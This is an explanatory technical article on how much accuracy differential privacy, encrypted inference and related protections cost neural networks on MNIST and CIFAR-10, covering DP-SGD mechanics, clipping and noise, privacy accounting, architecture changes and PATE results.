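# How much accuracy privacy protection costs neural networks: the evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10

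## What is being protected, and how is the accuracy cost measured?

Privacy-preserving machine learning aims to build useful models without exposing the people whose data those models learn from or process. Many of the models are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training tunes the parameters on labelled examples and can leave traces of individual examples in them. Running a trained network on a company's server creates a separate exposure, because users have to send their data there. Protections exist against both, but most of them change how the network trains or computes, and the changed network usually makes more mistakes than an unprotected one.

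How much accuracy a neural network loses to privacy protection depends on the case. NIST, the US standards agency, published final guidelines on one form of protection in 2025, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Researchers therefore measure the loss, and for networks that classify images they have mostly used two public datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In both, the network receives an image and picks one of ten classes. Its accuracy is the share of correct picks on test images not used in training.

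### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28×28 pixels. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe how they assembled it from two older collections, one written by US Census Bureau employees and one by high-school students. The employees' digits were much cleaner, so the training and test sets each take half their digits from each collection. No writer appears in both sets. The digits are already scaled and centred, so users have almost no preparation to do. The task is easy by present standards. In their list of results, a plain linear classifier gets 12% of the test digits wrong, and a committee of 35 convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image) gets 0.23% wrong.

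CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all 32×32-pixel colour photographs. It has 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The objects vary in pose, lighting and background far more than digits do, and each image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* reports a baseline error rate of 18% for an early convolutional network, or 11% when its training included altered copies of the images. Good networks now have error rates below 5%.

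Privacy researchers adopted MNIST and CIFAR-10 because other researchers already used them. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, tested their private training method on both, and most later work on private image classification has tried to beat their results. The datasets are also small enough to make repeated experiments practical. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, did five independent training runs per result on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1.27 million training photographs, the computation required restricted them to a single random seed and a very limited search for good settings when they trained without outside data.

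MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public datasets that stand in for sensitive ones, such as medical scans. Their own images rarely need protection, though the UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that CIFAR-10 may contain sensitive material by accident because its images come from the web. The repository notes that the maintainers of Tiny Images, CIFAR-10's much larger parent collection, withdrew that collection for this reason. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) doubt that progress on the stand-ins carries over to sensitive data. They still recommend keeping CIFAR-10 as a benchmark for networks that train without outside data, since its popularity makes it possible to track how far private training lags behind ordinary training.

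### What each protection hides, and from whom

The standard test of whether a network leaks its training data is membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that membership alone can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, for example, anyone who finds out that a person's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis.

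Their attack needs only the ability to send inputs to the model and read the probabilities it returns. Networks often respond differently to examples from their training set, for instance with higher confidence. To learn this difference, the attacker trains several "shadow models", which imitate the target but have training sets the attacker knows. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members of those training sets from their outputs on non-members. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% and 74% respectively. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe the usual test as an equal mix of members and non-members, so blind guessing scores 50%.

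If a model finds a link between a visible trait and a disease, that link exposes everyone with the trait, including people whose data the model was not trained on. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid this. Privacy of training data therefore covers only what a person's own record adds.

**Training with differential privacy (DP)** protects that contribution with a mathematical guarantee. The training procedure limits how far any one example can move the parameters and masks the rest with random noise. This protects people in the training set from anyone who obtains the finished network. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training procedure, reads every parameter, and controls all the other training records. DP training does not protect a user who later sends an image to the network, and it does not keep the network's behaviour secret. As *A Privacy-Preserving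 Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) points out, an outsider can still query the model and train a copy on its answers.

**Encrypted inference** protects the user who sends the image. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. The user encrypts an image and sends it to the server, which runs the network on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted prediction that only the user can decrypt. *CryptoNets* (Dowlin, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this on MNIST with a cloud service that learns neither the image nor the prediction. Encrypted inference is slow because, as *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) explains, every operation on encrypted values takes far more computation than ordinary arithmetic. These systems usually assume that the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it carries out the computation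 correctly but tries to learn what it can. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), a recent system of this type, adopts that assumption and doesn't try to hide the model from the server. The training set isn't protected either, because a decrypted prediction is the same as an ordinary one and a user can run a membership inference attack with it.

**Empirical defences**, like DP training, aim to hide who was in the training set, but they come without a proof. Aerni and colleagues list the main techniques: training the network against a simulated attacker, changing its loss function or its reported confidence, and giving it only indirect access to the private data, for example through synthetic images. The evidence for such a defence is that known attacks do badly against it, but a better attack could succeed. Designers use these defences in the hope of keeping accuracy higher than DP training allows.

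Accuracy measured under encrypted inference reflects protection of the user's image but not the training set, and the reverse is true for DP training. A hospital that wanted to protect both would need both methods and would have to accept the accuracy loss from each.

### The definition of differential privacy

Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm. Here it is the whole training procedure, which takes in a dataset and puts out a trained network. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

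$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

For Abadi and colleagues, a record is one image with its label, present in one dataset and absent from the other. The set $S$ can be anything an attacker might look for, such as "all networks that are more than 99% confident about this particular photograph". The probabilities come from randomness in the training, mainly the added noise. The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so it limits how much a record can raise or lower a probability.

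The number ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome, leaving δ aside. With ε = 0 the record makes no difference, so the network can learn nothing from it. If an outcome has a probability of 1% when a certain photograph is missing from the training set, including the photograph can raise that probability to at most 1.6% under ε = 0.5, 2.7% under ε = 1 and 20% under ε = 3. Because the factor grows exponentially with ε, it reaches about 2,981 under ε = 8, and the limit is just short of 100%. A low ε gives strong protection because whatever an attacker observes would have been nearly as likely without the record, so it is poor evidence that the record was there. Actual attacks may fall well short of these limits.

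*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) defines δ (delta) as the probability that the privacy guarantee may fail. It has to be tiny, because an algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition of differential privacy (DP) even at ε = 0. With δ = 1/N, where N is the number of training records, that algorithm would expose one person out of N on average. De and colleagues therefore suggest keeping δ below 1/N as a rule of thumb. For datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, the customary value is 10⁻⁵. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and an accuracy figure for DP training means little without it.

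The privacy guarantee holds however the network is later used, and Mokhtari and colleagues stress that its owner can publish it without further privacy loss. But the guarantee covers single records, so it is weaker for a person who contributed many. Half of MNIST's training digits come from a collection in which 500 writers produced 58,527 images, about 117 each. The standard bound for a group of records multiplies ε by the size of the group, so ε = 1 for each image becomes ε = 117 for all 117 images from one writer, which is no meaningful protection.

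### Gap, ratio and baseline

The simplest measure of accuracy cost is the accuracy gap, which is the accuracy of an unprotected network (the non-private baseline) minus that of the protected one, in percentage points. The error ratio is the protected network's error rate divided by the baseline's.

The accuracy gap and the error ratio can give different impressions. Suppose that protection lowers accuracy from 99% to 98% on one task and from 95% to 90% on another. The gaps are 1 point and 5 points, but the error ratio is 2 in both cases, because on a test set of 10,000 images the mistakes rise from 100 to 200 and from 500 to 1,000. The gap is bound to look small on an easy task like MNIST, where the baseline makes so few errors that multiplying them adds little to the total. On a hard task, the ratio can look mild even when thousands more images are misclassified. Small gaps are also hard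 to measure reliably. With 10,000 test images, chance differences in which images are included can shift a measured accuracy of 99% by about 0.2 points either way, and one of 80% by about 0.8.

Both measures depend on the baseline. Some researchers use the same architecture trained without protection, while others use the best model known for the task. The following figures all come from De and colleagues, who report their own results and those of the cryptographers Tramèr and Boneh. The ImageNet network was also trained on a huge outside collection of photographs, while the CIFAR-10 networks were trained only on CIFAR-10.

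| Protected network | Accuracy | Baseline | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 8 | 86.7% | same network, 88.5% | 1.8 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet, ε = 8 | 86.7% | best known model in 2022, 91.0% | 4.3 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ScatterNet, ε = 3 | 69.3% | same network, 71% | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ScatterNet, ε = 3 | 69.3% | Wide-ResNet, over 95% | over 25.7 | over 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet, ε = 3 | 70.7% | Wide-ResNet, over 95% | over 24.3 | over 5.8 |

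Changing the baseline more than doubles the gap on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it can make the accuracy loss look either negligible or severe. Tramèr and Boneh trained a simple linear classifier on features from a ScatterNet, a wavelet-based image-feature extractor that learns nothing from data. This classifier reaches only 71% accuracy without privacy and loses less than two points with it. The Wide-ResNet, a standard deep network, loses over 24 points but is still slightly more accurate than the ScatterNet classifier when both are trained with privacy. Ranking the two by their gap to the same architecture without privacy would therefore favor the less accurate private classifier.

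A baseline of the same architecture isolates the protection's effect on a given network, which researchers need to know to improve the method. For somebody deciding whether to adopt the protection, the best available model is the fairer comparison, because some of the lost accuracy comes from settling for a weaker architecture. The error ratio is especially sensitive to the choice of baseline when accuracy is high. A private MNIST network with 98% accuracy would have an error ratio of 1.2 against the 98.3% baseline that Abadi and colleagues used, and of almost 9 against the committee of 35 networks.

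Weak comparisons can also unfairly favour one protection over another. Aerni and colleagues examined the evaluations of five empirical defences. Most of the designers had argued that their defences kept more accuracy than DP training. None of the five evaluations included a DP-trained network with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although better training techniques combined with a privacy budget too loose to guarantee anything would have produced one.

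## How does private training change a network, and where is accuracy lost?

Most neural networks with a differential privacy guarantee are trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced for deep networks in 2016. DP-SGD changes only the training process. The finished network classifies images in the same way as an ordinary network, so its extra mistakes come from worse parameters or from leaving out useful components that conflict with private training.

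DP-SGD limits each training example's influence at every training step, where a bound is easy to enforce. Training the network normally and adding noise to the final parameters would be simpler, but Abadi and colleagues rejected this method. Nobody generally has a tight bound on how far one example can move a deep network's final parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the network.

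### One step of DP-SGD

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. At each step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm picks a batch of examples and computes the gradient of their average loss. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The algorithm then moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. A step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

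1. Each of the $N$ training examples enters the batch independently with probability $q = B/N$, so a batch has $B$ examples on average.
2. The algorithm computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example $i$ in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, which means that it scales down any gradient longer than a fixed bound $C$ until its length is $C$:
$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)}$$
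4. It sums the clipped gradients, adds noise $z$ once to the sum, and divides by $B$:
$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + z\Big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$
5. It updates the parameters $\theta$, with a learning rate $\eta$ that controls the length of the step:
$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \tilde g$$

The noise is drawn independently for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Adding or removing one image changes the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most $C$, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size. The noise is added once per batch, so a larger batch spreads the same noise over more images.

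Ordinary training sometimes uses clipping too, for stability, but clipping the average gradient is usually enough for that purpose. It would not give the same privacy protection, because one image with an enormous gradient could still reverse the direction of the average. Even a small detail like the division in stage 4 affects the privacy analysis. Abadi and colleagues divide by the expected batch size, while some later versions divide by the number of images actually in the batch. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats these as two different mechanisms.

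### The privacy accountant

Every training step uses the private data and reveals a little more about it. A procedure called a privacy accountant computes the total privacy budget (ε, δ) used over all steps. Sampling each batch at random keeps the amount revealed per step low, because an image outside the batch doesn't affect that step.

Before 2016, the best general method for adding up the costs was the strong composition theorem, which works for any kind of noise and therefore can't exploit the shape of a particular one. Abadi and colleagues replaced it with the moments accountant, which is specific to the noise in DP-SGD. It follows a quantity called the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with a given record in the dataset and its probability without that record. Since the noise is random, so is the privacy loss, and it is large for some outputs and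 small or negative for others. For each step $t$ and each of a range of positive numbers λ, the accountant computes a bound

$$\alpha_t(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \cdot \text{privacy loss}}\big],$$

where the expectation is for the worst possible pair of datasets. These bounds simply add up over the steps, and the total converts into a privacy budget through

$$\delta = \min_\lambda \exp\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\Big).$$

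From this, Abadi and colleagues derive how much noise is enough for $T$ steps:

$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The theorem leaves the constant $c$ unspecified, so the relation shows how the quantities scale, and people who train networks compute actual budgets numerically. The relation holds only if ε is below a constant multiple of $q^2T$. Halving ε or quadrupling the number of steps doubles the required noise. Under strong composition, the required noise is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(T/\delta)}$.

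The moments accountant gives a much smaller ε than strong composition for the same training run. With batches of 600 from the 60,000 MNIST training images (q = 0.01), σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε after 100 epochs (passes through the data), or 10,000 steps, is 1.26 under the moments accountant and 9.34 under strong composition. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 3.5 in the first case and 11,400 in the second. After 400 epochs, the two values of ε are 2.55 and 24.22. The tighter bound lets someone with a fixed privacy budget train with less noise, which raises accuracy. Later accountants, based on Rényi differential privacy and on numerical privacy-loss distributions, give even tighter bounds.

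The calculation assumes independent sampling, but few programs sample that way. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data and cut it into batches of equal size because this was more efficient. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, write that most implementations still shuffle, while the reported ε assumes independent sampling, although earlier work has proved that shuffling can give weaker privacy guarantees. The effect on accuracy seems negligible. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, repeated their experiments with independent sampling and found no difference. The mismatch therefore makes published values of ε more doubtful than the accuracies reported with them.

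### What clipping loses

De and colleagues list three differences between DP-SGD and ordinary training: clipping, noise and a limit on the number of steps. Each can lower accuracy.

Clipping does harm even without noise. Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$ and three training examples, with losses $\tfrac12 x^2$, $\tfrac12 x^2$ and $\tfrac12 (x-9)^2$. Ordinary training settles at the mean of 0, 0 and 9, which is 3. If C = 1, the third example's gradient is clipped to a length of at most 1, and training settles at 0.5, where the other two gradients have length 0.5 each and cancel it. Training for longer doesn't help. The systematic difference between the average clipped gradient and the true average gradient is called the clipping bias. It reduces the influence of examples with long gradients, which are often the unusual ones. Some of this bias is hard to avoid because DP-SGD protects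 such examples by limiting their influence.

Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give simple examples in which clipping keeps training from reaching the optimum. They also note that DP-SGD often works well with a small clipping threshold $C$, although earlier theory implied that a small $C$ should make training much worse. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that the bias from clipping is unavoidable in general. The error includes a term of order $\min(s^2, s^4/C^2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the gradients across examples, and lowering the learning rate doesn't remove this term.

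A higher C reduces the bias, but the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so doubling C doubles the noise. Once C exceeds the length of the longest gradient, raising it further only adds noise. As a compromise, Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training.

De and colleagues think noise may be a bigger problem than the bias from clipping. They cite earlier findings that a wide range of values for the clipping threshold C works about equally well, as long as C is small enough and the learning rate is adjusted to match. When C is below the length of every gradient, all clipped gradients have the same length and differ only in direction, so lowering C further only changes their scale. Training still goes well in this case, even though the bias is at its worst.

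A recent attempt to reduce clipping bias fits this view. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single limit on gradient length with one that is looser in directions where gradients tend to be large, while keeping the total variance of the noise the same. Accuracy rose by 0.25 points on MNIST and 1.3 points on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, compared with ordinary DP-SGD. The method removes only part of the bias, so these modest gains don't prove that clipping is harmless.

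### What the noise costs

To see how large the noise is, compare its length with that of the gradient it covers. If the network has $d$ parameters, the noise vector has $d$ entries of typical size $\sigma C$, and its length is about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the batch size gives $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/B$. No clipped gradient is longer than C, so their average isn't either. The length of the noise relative to the largest possible average gradient is therefore about

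$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

The network that Abadi and colleagues trained on MNIST has about 71,000 parameters outside its fixed input layer. With σ = 4 and B = 600, the ratio of noise to signal is about 1.8. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments has 551,000 parameters, and with the same σ and B its ratio would be about 5. In both cases the noise is longer than the signal. The true ratios are higher still, because the average clipped gradient has length C only if every gradient in the batch is at least that long and they all point the same way. The calculation is a simplification. For example, Abadi and colleagues clip each layer's gradient separately, not the whole network's gradient at once.

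Networks can learn despite such ratios because the noise has no preferred direction. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Along the true gradient, the noise in this example has a standard deviation of only $\sigma C/B$, which is less than 1% of C. Noise also partly averages out over steps. If the gradient kept the same direction for 100 steps, the signal would grow 100-fold and the noise only about 10-fold, so a noise-to-signal ratio of 5 would drop to 0.5. Real gradients change direction as the network learns, so the benefit is smaller.

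Steps have to be short for the noise to average out. Tramèr and Boneh found that the best learning rate for DP-SGD is about a tenth of the best rate for training with clipping but no noise. They then trained CIFAR-10 networks at both rates, with and without noise. At the high rate, networks learned quickly without noise, but adding noise did severe damage. At the low rate, noise made little difference, but an ordinary convolutional network learned slowly with or without it. Noise therefore does much of its damage by requiring a low learning rate, which slows learning. Training for more steps to compensate uses up more of the privacy budget.

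Because of the factor $\sqrt{d}$, many researchers expected smaller networks to do better, but the evidence is mixed. Tramèr and Boneh replaced the 551,000-parameter network with one of 168,000 parameters, which cuts the ratio in the example from 5 to 2.7, but accuracy hardly changed. Abadi and colleagues widened the hidden layer of their MNIST network and saw no loss of accuracy.

Zhang (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, reports a clear benefit from freezing some parameters after a warm-up with ordinary DP-SGD and adding noise only to the rest. In the networks Zhang examined, a tenth of the parameters accounted for 86% of the squared length of the gradient, so freezing others need not lose much signal. On CIFAR-10, even choosing the parameters at random beat full DP-SGD by about 4 to 9 points. But Zhang's full DP-SGD reached only 68% at ε = 8, while De and colleagues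 reached 81% at the same budget with a 40-layer network and no freezing. The number of parameters affects how much noise there is, but good training methods seem to matter more.

### The limit on training steps

Ordinary training can go on for as long as it helps. The unprotected CIFAR-10 network that Abadi and colleagues based theirs on needed 500 epochs to reach its full accuracy of about 86%. Under a fixed privacy budget, more steps require a larger σ, which adds noise to every step, including the early ones. If σ and ε stay fixed, the permitted number of steps falls in proportion to $1/q^2$ as batches grow. Abadi and colleagues got poor results on CIFAR-10 with batches of 600 and had to use about 2,000, which under that rule cuts the number of steps by a factor of 11.

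The choice of batch size is less of a free gain than the ratio $\sigma\sqrt{d}/B$ makes it look. Substituting $q = B/N$ into the accountant's relation gives the noise per parameter in the average gradient:

$$\frac{\sigma C}{B} = c\,\frac{C\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{N\varepsilon}$$

The batch size cancels out, because a batch twice as large needs a σ twice as large for the same number of steps. The remaining choice is between a few steps with little noise and many steps with more. A larger batch still reduces the random variation from sampling the data, but, as *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) points out, it doesn't reduce the clipping bias.

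Experiments have found different effects of batch size on accuracy. Abadi and colleagues got their best accuracy with batches of roughly $\sqrt{N}$, about 245 for MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh saw similar accuracy over a range of batch sizes when they scaled the learning rate in proportion to batch size. De and colleagues, with a loose privacy budget of ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, found that accuracy improved steadily as batch size grew from 256 to 16,384, though beyond a certain size the larger batches needed more epochs and therefore more computation.

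Part of the explanation may be that the accountant's relation fails for small batches and loose budgets, where σ no longer falls in proportion to the batch size. Ertan and van Dijk prove a limit of this sort for a single pass through shuffled data in $M$ steps. If σ is below $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$, strong privacy is impossible against the worst-case attacker that differential privacy assumes. The threshold is 0.33 for 100 steps and 0.27 for 1,000, and in both cases a smaller σ means that ε is at least about 0.9. Cutting the batch size to a tenth, which raises the number of steps from 100 to 1,000, therefore lowers the threshold by less than a fifth, and the average gradient at the threshold contains about eight times as much noise.

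The noise required in each average gradient depends on the size of the dataset, $N$. With ten times as many training images, the same number of steps at the same ε needs only a tenth as much noise. This puts small datasets at a disadvantage, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 are both small by the standards of modern image classification.

Private networks often fail to fit even their own training images, because their gradients are noisy and the number of training steps is limited. In one of De and colleagues' experiments, a private network correctly classified 81.5% of its CIFAR-10 training images and 79.7% of the images held back for validation. Ordinary networks tend instead to fit the training set too closely. De and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, both lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, so they used neither.

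### How the errors combine

Zhang's analysis puts the sources of error into a single bound. For a network that updates all its parameters with a constant and sufficiently low learning rate, it reads

$$\frac1T\sum_t \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{2(L_0-L^*)}{\eta T}}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \mathbb{E}\lVert b_t\rVert^2}_{\text{clipping}} + \underbrace{\beta\eta\frac{\tau^2}{B}}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\beta\eta\frac{d\sigma^2C^2}{B^2}}_{\text{noise}}$$

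The left side is the average squared length of the true gradient during training, which is close to zero when the network is at a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss. On the right, $L_0$ is the loss at the start, $L^*$ is a lower limit on the loss, and $b_t$ is the clipping bias at step $t$. The constant $\tau^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients across examples, and $\beta$ limits how abruptly the gradient can change.

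If σ stayed fixed as training continued, a suitably decreasing η would shrink the optimisation, sampling and noise terms in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The clipping term may not shrink. Zhang shows that the length of $b_t$ is at most the average amount by which the lengths of the gradients exceed C. Setting C above all these lengths therefore removes the clipping term but increases the noise term.

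Zhang notes that σ can't stay fixed under a fixed privacy budget. Substituting the accountant's relation for σ makes the noise term grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$. Training for longer then reduces the optimisation error but increases the error from noise, which implies that there is a best number of steps. De and colleagues found such an optimum experimentally for each batch size they tried. Xu and colleagues' bound for their own method contains the same components, with sampling and noise grouped together.

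These results are upper limits on the length of a gradient and don't predict test accuracy. They show which settings affect which error, but not how much of a measured accuracy gap of, say, 15 points comes from each of clipping, noise and unfinished training.

### Changes to the network's design

DP-SGD also rules out batch normalisation, which most standard image networks have used for years. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the whole batch, which makes deep networks much easier to train. Each image therefore affects how the network processes all the others in the batch. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that the clipped gradients then depend on one another, so the usual bound on one example's influence fails. In a batch of 600, removing one image could also change the other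 599 clipped gradients, each by up to 2C. Their sum could in principle change by more than 1,000C, and noise meant to hide a change of C would be far too weak. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), one could clip the batch statistics and add noise to them too, but the privacy accounting would have to include that extra use of the data.

Most researchers use group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It divides the channels (the outputs of a layer's different filters) into groups and rescales the values in each group using only the image they come from. Each image's gradient stays independent of the other images, so group normalisation doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. When De and colleagues added it to a deep network whose batch normalisation they had removed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images rose by more than 15 points.

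Tramèr and Boneh also tried data normalisation, which rescales the features of an image by their mean and variance over the whole training set. It uses some of the privacy budget because the algorithm has to estimate these statistics with noise. They still preferred it for their CIFAR-10 classifier, which learned faster with it. Mokhtari and colleagues compared the two methods in several settings at ε = 3 and noticed that data normalisation did better in the cases where the unclipped gradients were larger.

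Private training also works better with a different activation function, the non-linear function that a network applies to each layer's output. The usual choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. In *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2021) found that the gradients of an MNIST network with ReLUs, measured before clipping, grew to more than five times their normal length under DP-SGD. Clipping removes more of a gradient when it is longer.

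Their replacement is a family of bounded functions called tempered sigmoids,

$$\phi(x) = \frac{s}{1+e^{-ax}} - o,$$

where $s$ sets the range of the output, $a$ the steepness and $o$ the offset. The common function tanh is the case $s = 2$, $a = 2$, $o = 1$. Bounded activations help because the gradient for a layer's weights is proportional to the values that enter the layer, which are the activations of the layer before. With tempered sigmoids, the gradients under DP-SGD were about as long as those of an unprotected ReLU network, so clipping removed less of them. On MNIST, accuracy at ε = 2.93 rose from 96.6% to 98.1%, though without privacy the two kinds of network did equally well, at 99.0%. An activation function can thus make no difference to ordinary training and still matter under DP-SGD.

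Papernot and colleagues also prove that reducing $a$ reduces the error from clipping, but only for logistic regression with two classes, a model without hidden layers. For deep networks, the evidence for tempered sigmoids is experimental. Plain tanh, which doesn't require tuning the three numbers, did nearly as well as the best tempered sigmoid on MNIST and gained about half as much on CIFAR-10.

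## How much accuracy does private training cost on MNIST?

The best private models trained only on MNIST get about 98.7% of the test digits right at ε ≈ 3, compared with 99.3% for the same kind of model trained without privacy. The gap was larger in 2016, when the first results for DP-SGD on deep networks came out. The results below include only ε because δ is usually 10⁻⁵.

### The 2016 experiment

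Abadi and colleagues used a small network that first reduces each image from 784 pixel values to 60 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images vary most. One hidden layer of 1,000 units then processes these numbers. Without privacy, the network reached 98.3% accuracy in about 100 epochs. With DP-SGD, it reached 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5.

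PCA also learns from the private images, so it needs its own privacy protection. Abadi and colleagues added noise to the matrix that PCA uses to compute its directions, which used up part of the privacy budget. PCA was still worth including, because accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points without it.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. An accuracy of 90% is barely better than the 88% that a linear classifier reaches without privacy, and later methods are much more accurate at similar privacy budgets.

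### Better results from the same data

In the first years after 2016, accuracy depended more on the training method than on the privacy budget. Tramèr and Boneh list results from several research groups, including 96.6% at ε = 1.2, 90.0% at ε = 2.5 and 93.2% at ε = 6.78, and the highest accuracy of these three was reached with the smallest budget.

Papernot and colleagues reached 98.1% accuracy at ε = 2.93 with bounded activation functions called tempered sigmoids, in a convolutional network with about 26,000 parameters. In *Losing Less* (2023), Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot retrained the same design with tanh activations and got 98.2% in the best of five runs at ε just under 3. They also designed a loss function for private training that begins with a squared error, which falls quickly, and gradually shifts its weight to the examples the network still gets wrong. The loss function helped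 less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and Boneh had already done better with a simpler model, a linear classifier on ScatterNet features. It reached 98.1% at ε = 1.2, 98.5% at ε = 2.0 and 98.7% at ε = 2.93, compared with 99.3% without privacy. A convolutional network on the same features was no more accurate. ScatterNet features are not learned from data, so this counts as training from scratch, although Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot describe the approach as needing public data.

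Most of these accuracies come from a search over many training settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Each trial reuses the private images, but the reported ε covers only one training run. Tramèr and Boneh argue that a full accounting is hard, since even the choice of architecture draws on earlier experiments with the same images. Across all the settings they tried at ε = 3, the linear ScatterNet classifier's accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 98.8%, with a median of 98.4%. An ordinary convolutional network's accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 98.2%, with a median of 97.4%. Someone who can't run a long search should expect a lower accuracy than the published one, especially with the convolutional network.

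### PATE: learning from a noisy vote

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) gives a differential privacy guarantee without DP-SGD. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced it and tested it on MNIST as follows:

1. They divided the 60,000 private training images into 250 separate shares of 240 images each.
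2. They trained one network, a "teacher", on each share by ordinary methods, with no clipping or noise.
3. To label a new image $x$, all the teachers vote. The system counts the votes $n_j(x)$ for each digit $j$, adds random noise to every count and releases only the winner:
$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_j \{\, n_j(x) + \text{noise}_j \,\}$$
4. A new network, the "student", trains on public images, a few of which carry labels from the vote. Only the student is published.

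The privacy guarantee relies on keeping the shares separate. Each private image is in only one share and can influence only one teacher, so changing it can move at most one vote from one digit to another. In the MNIST experiment, the noise had a scale of 20 votes, enough to hide such a change. The noise seldom changed the winner, because the leading digit was ahead by an average of more than 150 votes, or 60% of the teachers.

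The teachers can't serve as the final product. They have no privacy protection, so their parameters have to stay secret, and every vote they release uses up some of the privacy budget. The student needs only a fixed number of votes, so its ε stops growing once it is trained.

With so few training images, a single teacher got only 83.9% of the test digits right on average. The noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. The student reached 98.0% with just 100 labels and ε = 2.04. It did better than the vote because it also had thousands of unlabelled digits, and it learned what digits look like by telling these apart from artificial ones that another network generated. The same architecture trained directly on all the private images reached 99.2%. Using 1,000 labels raised the student's accuracy only to 98.1% and increased ε to 8.03.

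*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that skips close votes. It first checks, with added noise, whether the leading digit has about 200 of the 250 votes. If it does, the system adds fresh noise to the vote counts and releases the winner. Otherwise it gives no answer. Close votes use the most privacy budget and are the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them improves both privacy and accuracy. With 286 labels, the student reached 98.5% accuracy at ε = 1.97.

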